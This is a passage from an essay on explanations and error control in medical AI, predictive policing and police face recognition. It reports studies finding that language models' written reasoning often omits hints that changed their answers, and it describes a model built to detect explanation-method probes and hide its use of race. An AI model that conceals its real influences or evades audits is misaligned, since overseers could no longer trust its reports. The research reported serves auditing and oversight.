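Babic, Gerke and colleagues made a broader case against post-hoc explanations in *Science* in 2021. They criticized explanations from a second, simpler model that learns to imitate the black box's outputs but may not reach them in the same way. They call the result "ersatz understanding", because users feel they understand the black box better when they may not. Rudin argues that if an explanation matched the original model completely, nobody would need the original.

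The dilemma is less damaging for explanations of a single output. A LIME formula can be accurate for patients similar to the one being assessed even if it fails for everyone else, and a hospital can check it by changing the patient's recorded temperature and rerunning the model. Babic and colleagues' objection about robustness is harder to answer. Changing a few pixels in an image can produce a very different explanation, and even experts may not be able to say why. They also argue that imperfect explanations could mislead people investigating a mistake.

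A developer could deliberately build a model whose use of race does not show up in SHAP or LIME explanations. Both methods run the model on artificial records, some of which describe patients who could not exist. The model could detect such records and ignore race when scoring them, but use race to score real patients. Cinà and colleagues recommend keeping unrealistic records out of the SHAP calculation, which makes this deception harder.

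Babic and colleagues would rather regulators tested how a device performs when people use it, and let users see how its output changes when they vary the input. They make an exception for rationing. If a model decides which patients get access to a limited number of dialysis machines, they would prefer an interpretable model, even if it is somewhat less accurate, because patients should be able to know the procedure in advance.

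### In defence of imperfect explanations

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022), in *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*, reply that every technology fails in some ways. Many researchers misuse p-values, yet few people conclude that science should give up significance tests. Cinà and colleagues also reject the comparison between AI and drugs that work for unknown reasons. They think AI is more like an X-ray machine, which hospitals let only specialists operate because someone has to understand how it can go wrong.

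Cinà, Röber and colleagues see no need to choose between explanations and trials, since an explanation can expose an implausible model before a trial puts patients at risk. In 2022 they wrote that developers discard "the vast majority" of models this way. In the 2025 journal version of the paper, *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, they claim only that developers may discard some. They also now call explainable AI a useful tool against loss of control, rather than the main one. The weaker claims are easier to defend, as neither version gives a count of discarded models.

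Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that these explanations are approximations but argue that false models can still be useful, as idealisations are in science. In one experiment they cite, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its input changed. A doctor who can do this knows something about the system, even without knowing how it computes its output.

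They also make a version of the double standard argument, that human explanations are often biased and inaccurate too. Peters's reply applies here: people tend to act on the reasons they give, but a separate program's explanation doesn't change the model.

Both defences are more convincing for developers and auditors, who can follow up an explanation with further tests, than for a doctor with one patient. Ghassemi herself recommends using explanations to find flaws and biases in a system, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*. Abgrall and colleagues describe an intensive care model in which a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of death. A developer who sees this can remove the item before the model is used in a hospital where priests visit every patient. But Hatherley and colleagues cite a later study by Adebayo in which explanations often failed to expose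 a misleading pattern unless people already knew what to look for.

### The written reasoning of language models

Language models can produce an explanation by writing out steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike a heat map, this text can influence the answer, but the model may also use information that the text leaves out.

To test whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the answer changes to B, they check whether the reasoning mentions the professor. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in their tests Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of the cases where it had changed the answer, and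 the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a detailed account is not necessarily a more honest one.

Young repeated the test with 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions. The rate of disclosure ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. It also varied with the scoring method: three automated methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart for the same answers. Disclosure was least common for hints that appealed to consistency (35.5 per cent), followed by hints that reported the user's own opinion (53.9 per cent). The second kind is a particular concern in medicine, because doctors often tell the system which diagnosis they suspect. If the system gives the same diagnosis for that reason and its explanation doesn't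 mention this, the doctor will mistake the answer for an independent opinion.

A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the models' preliminary reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. A hospital that shows doctors only the final answers would therefore hide most of the disclosures from them.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can be incomplete without being unfaithful. They replaced the reasoning with three dots in cases where it had not mentioned the hint. In many of their experiments, this changed more than a fifth of the answers, so the reasoning had affected those answers despite what it left out. They also had models answer each question 128 times. If n of these answers followed the hint and c of those mentioned it, the chance of finding at least one mention in k attempts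 is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If 20 of 100 answers mention the hint, a reader of one answer has a 20 per cent chance of learning about it, and a reader of five has a 68 per cent chance. With the professor's hint, one small model reached nearly 90 per cent in 16 attempts, while two others stayed below 50. More attempts made little difference for hints in hidden formatting.

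This is a fair objection to calling all such reasoning a sham. But a doctor usually reads one answer, and an omission can mislead them even if it comes only from compression. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even without planted hints, and concludes that the written reasoning is more useful for rejecting bad outputs than for certifying good ones. A doctor who sees that the reasoning misquotes a blood test has grounds to distrust the diagnosis, but if every step looks right, they still don't know what else influenced it.

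A model's written reasoning may also become less informative. *The AI Black Box* (2025), a note from Massachusetts General Hospital's CLAI, distinguishes models that need to write out their steps to solve a hard problem from models that tend to do so but don't need to. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

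### Looking inside the network

Another line of research, mechanistic interpretability, examines the numbers that a network computes between input and output. Researchers look for the numbers that carry a piece of information, alter them, and see whether the output changes. This can reveal an influence that the written reasoning omits.

In 2025 Hiba Ahsan and colleagues applied this to language models doing clinical tasks. They found that the models stored a patient's gender largely in a few middle layers. Overwriting the values there changed predictions that depend on gender, such as the risk of depression. Information about race was more spread out and harder to alter. An auditor could use the same technique to test whether a model relies on gender even when the record does not state it.

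This is still far from a full explanation of a diagnosis. The researchers knew which piece of information they were looking for, and tracing one influence does not rule out others. The influence also may not be a mistake, since some diseases are more common in one sex. For now, the method can help a specialist answer a specific question about a model, but it cannot give a doctor a reliable list of reasons for one patient's score.

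### What happened when clinicians saw explanations

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states to read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judge how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Some saw only an AI system's predictions, while others also saw explanations in the form of heat maps on the chest X-rays. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the predictions, for example by making the system favour pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over.

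| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73.0 per cent without AI |
|---|---|
| Normal predictions | +2.9 points |
| Normal predictions with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased predictions | −11.3 points |
| Biased predictions with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to bias, which could easily be due to chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the experiment doesn't rule out a modest benefit. e-HAIL's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations pointed to irrelevant features such as low bone density, yet the clinicians' accuracy did not recover. A faithful explanation can therefore fail because people do not recognise what it implies. The clinicians were answering an online survey, and might have been more careful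 with real patients or less careful on a busy shift.

Attention may be part of the reason. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* describes an experiment in which intensive care doctors treated six simulated sepsis patients with advice from an AI system. The doctors looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but did not pay noticeably more attention to their explanations.

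Other results are more encouraging. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Julian Senoner and colleagues in which heat maps made radiologists 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions than the AI's output alone did. With the heat maps, radiologists were more likely to follow the AI's correct predictions and to overrule its wrong ones. A map that marks a suspected lesion gives a radiologist a spot to check, which may be easier than working out why a network has highlighted a bone.

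A third experiment found that explanations made little difference. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with an AI prediction and 88.5 per cent with a heat map as well. The last increase was not statistically significant, and it might have come from practice, because the heat map was always shown last.

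Staff can also err by ignoring good advice. In Copenhagen, a system analyses emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher if it detects a cardiac arrest. In an earlier test on recorded calls, it detected more arrests than dispatchers did, and faster. But in a randomised trial that Amann and colleagues describe, dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise a significantly larger share of arrests than those who received none, because they rarely acted on the alerts adequately. The system did not explain its alerts, which may have made it harder to trust, but it also raised many false alarms. The trial did not test whether explanations would have helped, and dispatchers have little time to read them during a cardiac arrest.

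### Clinicians working with language models

Language models give reasons for their advice in fluent prose. Two trials from 2025 suggest that this can make the advice more useful or merely more persuasive.

Ethan Goh and colleagues asked 92 American doctors how they would manage patients in difficult cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with only conventional resources, and spent about two minutes longer on each case. In Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six cases with advice from a later model, GPT-4o. Half of the doctors received deliberately wrong advice in three of the cases. They scored about 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the others, although consulting the advice was optional and all 44 had completed 20 hours of training in using AI.

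Newer models make fewer mistakes than these two did, so doctors get wrong advice less often. But that is no reason to expect doctors to notice the wrong advice they do get. Someone who has seen a system be right hundreds of times may check its next answer less carefully.

A machine can also check a person's decisions. In a 2025 study by OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, a language model reviewed clinicians' decisions during visits and warned them of possible mistakes. Doctors who later rated the records found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Clinicians form a view before the warning appears, so automation bias is less likely to shape it. But the study does not show how often anyone would catch the model's own errors.

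### When does a human reviewer count as error control?

Hospitals often describe the doctor who reads an AI system's output as the safeguard against its mistakes. Whether this is true depends on two rates. Suppose the system gives yes-or-no answers and is wrong in a proportion e of cases. The reviewer corrects a proportion c of its errors, but also overturns a proportion w of its correct answers. The error rate after review is then

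e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w.

Take a system that is wrong 5 per cent of the time and a reviewer who corrects 60 per cent of its errors. If the reviewer also overturns 4 per cent of its correct answers, the final error rate is 5.8 per cent, and the review has made things worse. If the reviewer overturns only 1 per cent, it falls to about 3 per cent. The task gets harder as systems improve. With a system that is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the same reviewer would have to overturn fewer than about 0.6 per cent of its correct answers to do any good. (Some errors matter more than others, so a hospital might accept extra false alarms to avoid missing a cancer.)

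A human reviewer is therefore a form of error control, but a hospital cannot assume that the review works, because signing off an output shows only that somebody was present. The reviewer needs an outcome audit as much as the software does. A hospital could slip cases with known answers into the reviewer's ordinary work, including some that the system gets wrong, and count how many errors the reviewer corrects and how many they introduce. Airports do something similar when they insert pictures of weapons into the images that baggage screeners see.

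Cinà and colleagues point out that European rules already regulate how users learn to operate medical devices. The Pakistani trial suggests that general training in AI is not enough. Reviewers probably also need practice on the particular system's mistakes, with quick feedback, so that they learn to connect a highlighted bone or an odd attribution with a wrong answer. They would need more practice after each update to the system.

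Hatherley and colleagues recommend "cognitive forcing", or making users think before they can accept an output. The software could, for example, hide its recommendation for 30 seconds or until the doctor has recorded an opinion. Recording an opinion first also keeps it independent, as with the FBI's fingerprint examiners. But a 30-second delay on each of 200 images adds 100 minutes to a radiologist's day. A hospital that bought the system to save radiologists' time has a reason to remove the delay, and some decisions, such as those during a cardiac arrest call, must be made immediately.

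A reviewer who notices an error must be able to act on it, by rejecting the output, ordering another test or asking a colleague. If managers question reviewers every time they disagree with the software but never when they agree, reviewers have a good reason to agree. Cinà and colleagues add that one doctor's doubts may reveal a fault that affects many patients. Doctors therefore need somewhere to report strange outputs, and someone at the hospital needs the power to switch the system off while engineers investigate.

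## Can police forces see their own errors?

Many police errors cannot be reported because nothing brings them to light. In medicine, the illness itself often exposes a mistake, as when a breast cancer that a radiologist missed grows until somebody finds a lump. But when officers search a man without good reason, he goes home, and any record of the search shows only that they found nothing. Police records also don't include burglaries that victims never report.

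Under *Terry v. Ohio*, a stop can be justified even if the search finds nothing, so somebody has to read the officer's grounds and judge them. In New York, a federal monitor does this. Queens Eagle's *NYPD units continued unconstitutional stops in 2025, federal monitor finds* reports that 83 per cent of stops by the police department's specialised patrol teams were legal, compared with 94 per cent for regular patrols. For searches, the figures were 62 and 79 per cent. The department had not audited the stops of one specialised unit between March 2023 and March 2026. Audits of records also miss any stop that an officer did not write down.

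### Selective labels

In machine learning, a label is the known outcome of a case. The computer scientist Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues used the term "selective labels" in 2017 for data in which a decision determines which outcomes become known. A court learns whether a defendant commits another crime before trial only if the judge releases them. Police learn whether somebody is carrying a weapon only if they search that person.

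Let D = 1 if officers search a person, and Y = 1 if the person has a weapon. Police records can give

P(Y = 1 | D = 1),

the share of searches that find a weapon, but not P(Y = 1 | D = 0), the share of unsearched people who have one. Suppose officers search 100 of the 1,000 people who pass through a station and find 10 weapons. The other 900 people may have had no weapons or 90, and the records would look the same. A model that learns from these searches learns only about people whom officers already found suspicious.

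Medicine has selective labels too, because doctors do biopsies only on patients with a suspicious finding. But an untreated illness often becomes apparent later, which supplies the missing label. The MASAI researchers waited two years for cancers that screening had missed to appear. In 2022 the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the physician Ziad Obermeyer studied emergency patients whom doctors had not tested for a heart attack. The patients their model rated as high-risk later had heart problems or died often enough to suggest that doctors should have tested them. In policing, if an officer doesn't search a man who is carrying a knife and he never uses it, no later event reveals the mistake.

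Lakkaraju and colleagues found a partial remedy for courts, based on some judges being more lenient than others. If a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants and a strict judge releases 800 of another 1,000, a researcher can have a model pick the 100 riskiest of the lenient judge's 900 and count the crimes committed by the remaining 800. If they committed fewer crimes than the strict judge's 800, the model chose better than the strict judge. This works only if the two judges receive similar defendants, as when the court assigns cases at random. Patrol officers choose whom to stop, so their cases don't meet this condition.

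### Feedback loops in predictive policing

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will happen so that police can send patrols there. If the patrols record more crime simply because they are present, their records can make the next forecast worse.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac examined this risk in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They used a national survey and census data to estimate where people in Oakland, California, used illegal drugs. Drug use appeared fairly evenly spread across the city, but police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two mostly poor, non-white areas as elsewhere. Lum and Isaac then ran a published version of PredPol, a commercial crime-forecasting algorithm, on the police records. It would have sent patrols mainly to areas where police already made many arrests, and would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents.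 When they simulated patrols that found 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, its forecasts for those places rose further.

PredPol's makers replied that they did not forecast drug crime, and used offences that victims tend to report, such as burglary. Company co-founder Jeffrey Brantingham and colleagues analysed a Los Angeles trial in 2018 and found no significant difference in the racial mix of arrests between days when officers followed the algorithm and days when they followed human analysts. This is evidence that the algorithm did not add to existing bias. But the analysts also relied on police records, so the trial could not show whether both methods were biased in the same way.

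A small example shows how the loop works. Two districts, North and South, have the same amount of crime. The police have one patrol, which they send each day to the district with more recorded crime. The patrol records two crimes a day wherever it goes, and nobody records crime in the other district. By chance, North starts with 101 recorded crimes and South with 100.

| Days | Recorded crimes, North | Recorded crimes, South | North's share |
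|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | 100 | 50% |
| 100 | 301 | 100 | 75% |
| 365 | 831 | 100 | 89% |

Each day the patrol follows the forecast to North and finds crime there, but it never visits South. An outcome audit based on police records would give the forecast a perfect score.

Danielle Ensign and colleagues analysed a less rigid version of this process in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018). They imagined an urn with balls of two colours, one for each district. The police draw a ball to decide where to go, put it back, and add another of the same colour if they find a crime. If patrols find crime even slightly more often in one district, that district's colour eventually fills almost the whole urn, and nearly all the patrols go there.

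Reports from the public weaken the loop but do not remove it. If residents of each district also report one crime a day, records grow by three a day in North and one a day in South. North's share of recorded crime then approaches 75 per cent instead of 100, but its share of actual crime is still 50 per cent.

The remedy that Ensign and colleagues propose is, in effect, to give less weight to crimes from heavily patrolled districts. Suppose that the patrol goes to North on 75 of 100 days and to South on 25, still recording two crimes a day. Dividing each count by the district's share of patrol days gives

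North: 150 / 0.75 = 200

South: 50 / 0.25 = 200,

which correctly shows that crime is equal. The police would have to keep a record of where patrols went and send some of them to every district, because the correction cannot work for a district with no patrols.

Nobody needs to understand the forecasting software to make this correction. Reading it might not expose the problem, since "go where there is most recorded crime" is a clear rule. The reader would also have to ask how the crimes were recorded, much as the pneumonia researchers had to ask how hospitals had treated patients with asthma.

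Crimes reported by victims provide a more independent check. In 2023 journalists at The Markup compared 23,631 of the software's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with crimes later reported to the police. Fewer than 100 matched a crime of the predicted type. But victims do not report every crime, so an auditor needs something like a household survey to learn about the rest.

### Testing Britain's face searches

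Face recognition is easier to audit, because a laboratory knows who is in its test photographs. British police use it to search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs taken in custody. An officer submits a picture, often from a security camera, and the software returns a list of similar faces. Police call this retrospective face recognition because it happens after the event.

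The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of the database's software, which the company Cognitec made. The laboratory used pictures of 401 volunteers and about 180,000 custody photographs, divided equally among Asian, Black and white men and women. In 3,513 searches for volunteers whose photographs were in the database, the software ranked the correct photograph first in all but three. But a system that always returns its best guess will also return somebody when the person sought is not in the database.

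Police can prevent this by setting a threshold, the minimum similarity score for a match. In the table, a false positive means that a search for someone who is not in the database returned a face scoring above the threshold.

| Threshold | True matches found | False positives, white | False positives, Asian | False positives, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
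| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 9.9 per cent for Black women and 0.4 per cent for Black men, so a single figure for all Black people hides how much higher the rate was for women. Raising the threshold to 0.90 eliminated false positives in this test, but the software then missed a larger share of true matches for Black people, finding 87 per cent of them, compared with 91 per cent for white people and 98 per cent for Asian people.

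A false match harms somebody in the database, who may become a suspect because they look like the person in the submitted picture. The laboratory estimated who these people would be if police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests, with a threshold of 0.70. Black women made up about 1 per cent of the arrests but 9 per cent of the false matches at the top of the list, while white men made up 69 per cent of the arrests and 29 per cent of those matches. The laboratory also notes that the choice of whom to search for can affect these shares more than the software's bias does.

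The volunteers' photographs were generally sharp, unlike many pictures from security cameras. The real database is also about 105 times as large, which gives every submitted face many more chances to resemble a stranger's. If each photograph had the same independent chance of a false match, a false positive rate of 0.2 per cent in the test would become

1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁰⁵ ≈ 19 per cent

in the full database. The true figure could be quite different, because blurred pictures tend to produce lower scores and the photographs are not independent. A test on pictures from real cases would be needed to find out.

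### The threshold that police lowered again

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold after the laboratory told police chiefs about the bias in September 2024. The change greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council soon reversed the change.

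The forces' concern was reasonable, because a higher threshold does miss real offenders. But the fall from 56 to 14 per cent does not show how many good leads they lost, because those figures combine true and false matches. Police could have measured the loss without knowing how the software compares faces, by taking a sample of past cases in which other evidence had established who was in the picture and running each search at both settings.

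The council and the Home Office, the government department responsible for policing, refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. But the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) states that the software finds more than 99 per cent of true matches at the operational setting. In the laboratory's results, the software reached 99 per cent only at thresholds of 0.80 and below, where the differences between ethnic groups were large.

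The public and the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), learned of the bias more than a year after police chiefs did. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator, despite regular meetings. The outcome audit had worked insofar as it found the fault and a setting that reduced it. But the people who received the results also wanted more leads, and nobody outside the police and the Home Office could object.

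Newer software may remove much of the problem. The police were using version 5.5 of Cognitec's program when version 5.9 was available, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec says later versions are more accurate and much less biased. The Home Office has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia, and says police can use it at settings with no significant differences between groups. Police were still testing it in November 2026.

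### What a clean record is worth

Wilding and Boffey found in the council's documents that, by November 2025, British forces had reported no wrongful arrests resulting from searches of the national database. This is reassuring only to the extent that forces would notice and report such arrests.

The rule of three can be adapted to answer this. Suppose that police make n searches, that each leads to a wrongful arrest with probability p, and that a wrongful arrest comes to light with probability d. The expected number of reported cases is npd. If there are no reports, the highest rate that the record does not rule out is about

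p ≈ 3 / (nd),

which corresponds to np = 3/d wrongful arrests. If every case comes to light, a clean record is compatible with up to three wrongful arrests. If only 1 in 100 does, it is compatible with 300. Making more searches does not help, because the number of searches has dropped out of the formula.

A November 2026 report by His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS) suggests d is low. According to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, forces make more than 300,000 facial recognition searches a year but often lack the information to say how much these contribute to investigations. The inspectors could not establish whether the software's bias had led to any wrongful arrests. Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against surveillance, lists the arrest of Alvi Choudhury, whom police held for nine hours,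 as wrongful.

British police may treat a face recognition match only as a lead, and investigators must look for other evidence before acting on it, but inspectors found that they did not always do so. In a Home Office survey of 779 users of the database, about a third were wrong or unsure about whether a match counts as evidence of identification. Nearly two-thirds could not remember any training on face recognition in the previous year. Only 13 per cent of eligible users took part, so the figures may not represent the rest, but they show that many people who are supposed to apply the rule are unfamiliar with it.

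Forces are also supposed to audit at least 1 per cent of their searches. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* gives the results for England and Wales. Two forces audited the required number and ten audited more. Seven had not appointed an auditor, two had auditors who could not access the database, and 22 sent an incomplete return or none.

In Scotland, missed matches may have gone unnoticed. Computer Weekly's *Scottish police hold almost no data on facial recognition use* reports that a 2025 review by the Scottish biometrics commissioner and police inspectorate found that Police Scotland kept no figures on false positives or false negatives. Only 2 per cent of its searches produced a possible match. One likely cause was a software fault that saved custody photographs too small, making many of them impossible to search. An officer who gets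 no match cannot tell whether the suspect has never been arrested or has an unusable photograph.

The searches can still be useful. HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* says they help officers identify suspects, missing people and the dead, and reduce the need to publish suspects' pictures. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales study in which identification typically took minutes instead of about 14 days. In one case, police used the technology on pictures from a bus and arrested a man within 48 hours of his attack on a woman. He was later jailed for life. Faster identification can also clear an innocent suspect sooner. But these examples come from successful searches, and forces would need records of the unsuccessful ones to work out how often the technology helps.

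### Why live cameras are easier to check

Police also use live face recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. An officer who receives an alert can stop the person and check their identity, so most false alerts come to light within minutes. This let police count the false alerts in the Western Australian trial. In a trial in Croydon, London, the Metropolitan Police reported one false alert among almost half a million faces, although Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* notes that the force had not released its full evaluation.

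The researchers who tested the system used by Essex Police knew who had walked past, so, unlike the police in Western Australia, they could also count missed faces. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police pause* reports that the system identified only 50.7 per cent of people on the watchlist at the setting police used, while false identifications were extremely rare. It was also more likely to identify Black participants correctly than participants from other groups. A wanted Black person therefore had a higher chance of being caught than a wanted white person, a bias that a count of false alerts would not have revealed. Essex Police paused its use of the system after the study (Wilding and Booth, *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*).

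The ICO audited five forces and similarly found, in *Facial recognition in policing*, that they generally complied better with data protection law when they used live cameras than when they searched stored photographs. A van with cameras on the roof attracts attention, whereas an officer can search a database without anyone outside the force knowing.

### Missing reviews in New York

New York's police department requires a second examiner to review each possible match and a supervisor to approve it before an investigator receives it. In November 2026 the department's inspector general, part of the city's Department of Investigation, reported on whether this happens, and Biometric Update's *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches* summarises the findings. The main face recognition unit carried out about 26,000 analyses in 2025. In the Intelligence Division, a separate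 unit, about 33 per cent of searches recorded in 2024 and 2025 were marked as having had no supervisory review. The written rules were unclear about when the division needed one. Some units did not document second examiners' reviews, so the inspector general could not easily tell whether those reviews had happened.

The software also included tools for altering a picture before a search, such as a paintbrush, that went beyond what department policy allowed. Officials acknowledged that some former examiners had edited pictures extensively. If an examiner paints in part of a blurred face, the software may correctly find someone who resembles the painted face, but its measured accuracy on real photographs is little evidence that this is the right person. A 2025 city law requires police to keep both the original and the edited version of an altered picture and to audit their face searches every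 year. The department had rejected similar recommendations in 2022.

The inspector general found that the department "largely" complied with the city's law on surveillance technology. The department has since moved the Intelligence Division's searches into a central unit with a common record system, and it says that a match alone cannot justify an arrest. But the department had no routine way to check new federal test results for changes in the software's accuracy after updates.

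The NYPD's safeguards did not protect Trevis Williams, whom officers arrested in April 2025 after a face search. The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* quotes Williams as saying that the suspect was 5 feet 6 inches tall, while he is 6 feet 2. Checking his height would have been enough to cast doubt on the match. He spent two days in custody, and the case was later dismissed.

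Williams's lawyers at the Legal Aid Society, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, have seen seven wrongful arrests involving face recognition in five years. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine nationwide by March 2026, while Clare Garvie counts at least 16. The totals differ partly because they come from lawyers, journalists and researchers, who learn about a case when somebody challenges an arrest. A person who pleads guilty to a minor offence to get out of jail may never appear in any count.

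### Detroit's stricter rules

A force that restricts its searches can still arrest the wrong person, as happened in Detroit. Police there wrongly arrested Robert Williams and Michael Oliver after misidentifications in 2019. In 2023 they arrested Porcha Woodruff for robbery and carjacking and held her for 11 hours, although she was eight months pregnant and the woman in the surveillance footage was not.

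In 2024 Detroit settled Robert Williams's lawsuit. The city already barred officers from arresting anyone on a face recognition match alone. Under the settlement, they also cannot rely on a match plus a witness who picks the same person from a photo line-up. The software selects people who look like the offender, so a witness may easily choose the same wrong person. The police must have separate evidence linking the suspect to the crime. The city also agreed to train officers and to review earlier cases in which police had used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

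Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* reports that searches fell from 136 in 2021 to 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and 9 in 2025. It mentions no wrongful arrest after Woodruff's. None of the new rules required anyone to understand how the software compares faces, so this looks like a success for error control.

It is hard to say how much safer each search has become. Even if one search in 100 still led to a wrongful arrest, there would be about a 69 per cent chance of seeing none in the 37 searches of 2024 and 2025. The number of searches had also begun to fall before the settlement. It is fairly clear, though, that a force that runs 9 searches a year exposes far fewer people to a false match than one that runs 136.

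The number of crimes left unsolved because police decided not to run a search is unknown. Only one of the nine searches in 2025 produced a lead, which suggests that the police did not lose much on those cases, but there are no results for the searches they decided not to run, which is another case of selective labels. Detroit could estimate the loss by listing serious crimes for which it had a usable picture of a suspect but ran no search, and comparing how many it solved with the figure for similar crimes in 2021.

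Evidence from other cities suggests that Detroit's rules could have left some crimes unsolved. In 2024 the criminologist Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues compared 268 American cities and found that police use of face recognition was associated with lower rates of homicide and other serious violence. Cities that buy the technology may differ from others in ways the study could not measure, so it does not show how many crimes Detroit's rules left unsolved. But a city that counts only wrongful arrests will tend to make its rules too strict, and counting only leads has the opposite effect.

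### Police reports drafted by AI

Most of these checks depend on what officers write down, and AI now drafts some of that. In 2024 Axon, an American maker of body cameras and Tasers, introduced Draft One. The program transcribes audio from an officer's body camera, and a language model turns the transcript into a report. The officer fills in gaps, corrects mistakes and signs the report.

Departments hope that software that drafts reports will give officers more time on patrol. In a randomised trial in Manchester, New Hampshire, published in 2024, Ian Adams and colleagues found that the software did not make officers write reports any faster. A good draft might still be more complete than an officer's own account, but the software can also make errors that no officer would. During a test in Heber City, Utah, a program produced a report in which an officer turned into a frog, because the film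 *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background.

Plausible errors in police reports drafted by software are a more serious risk than absurd ones, which anyone would notice. If a draft says that a man reached for his waistband, an officer might accept the sentence without being sure that it happened, and the sentence could then serve as a ground for a search. If nobody has kept the draft, a lawyer who later questions the officer cannot find out whether the officer or the software wrote the sentence.

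The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, reported in 2025 that Draft One did not keep the original draft. It quoted an Axon product manager as saying this was deliberate, to spare police and prosecutors extra work disclosing documents. Axon's defenders can reply that officers have never had to keep their rough drafts, that the officer remains responsible for the signed report, and that the camera recording still exists. The recording is the best evidence of what people said, but it does not show which words the software proposed or whether the officer changed them.

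In October 2025, California enacted SB 524, which requires any police report written wholly or partly with AI to be labeled as such. The officer must sign the report to confirm that they have reviewed it and that the facts are correct. The department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the final report. It must also keep an audit trail that identifies who used the software and which recordings the software drew on.

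These records would let a department measure how often officers catch the software's mistakes. An auditor could compare 200 drafts with the camera recordings and then with the signed reports. If the drafts contained 50 errors and 40 of them were gone from the signed reports, officers would be catching 80 per cent. The auditor could also count errors that officers added, but could not use the recordings to check what an officer saw before switching the camera on.

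## Is a person owed reasons even when the system is accurate?

California's rules on police reports preserve records so that people can find errors. Some philosophers think people have a right to reasons even when errors are rare. To separate this claim from safety, suppose that a court uses an opaque system to decide which defendants to jail before trial. The system is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, while the best judge is wrong in 10 per cent. (Assume that someone has measured these rates despite selective labels.) What could a defendant still complain about?

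She may complain that she is one of the 2 per cent. Among 10,000 defendants, the system gets 200 wrong, compared with 1,000 for the judge. If reasons would allow lawyers to correct 100 of the 200 mistakes, withholding the reasons harms 100 people unnecessarily. But a supporter of error control could accept this argument, because it is still about errors. To establish a separate right to reasons, she needs a complaint that she could make even if the decision about her was correct.

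### Acting on decisions and contesting them

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases the right on "informed self-advocacy", which combines people's abilities to have a say in the rules that govern them, plan their lives to meet those rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes or unfairness. These abilities matter most in institutions that people cannot avoid and where others have authority over them.

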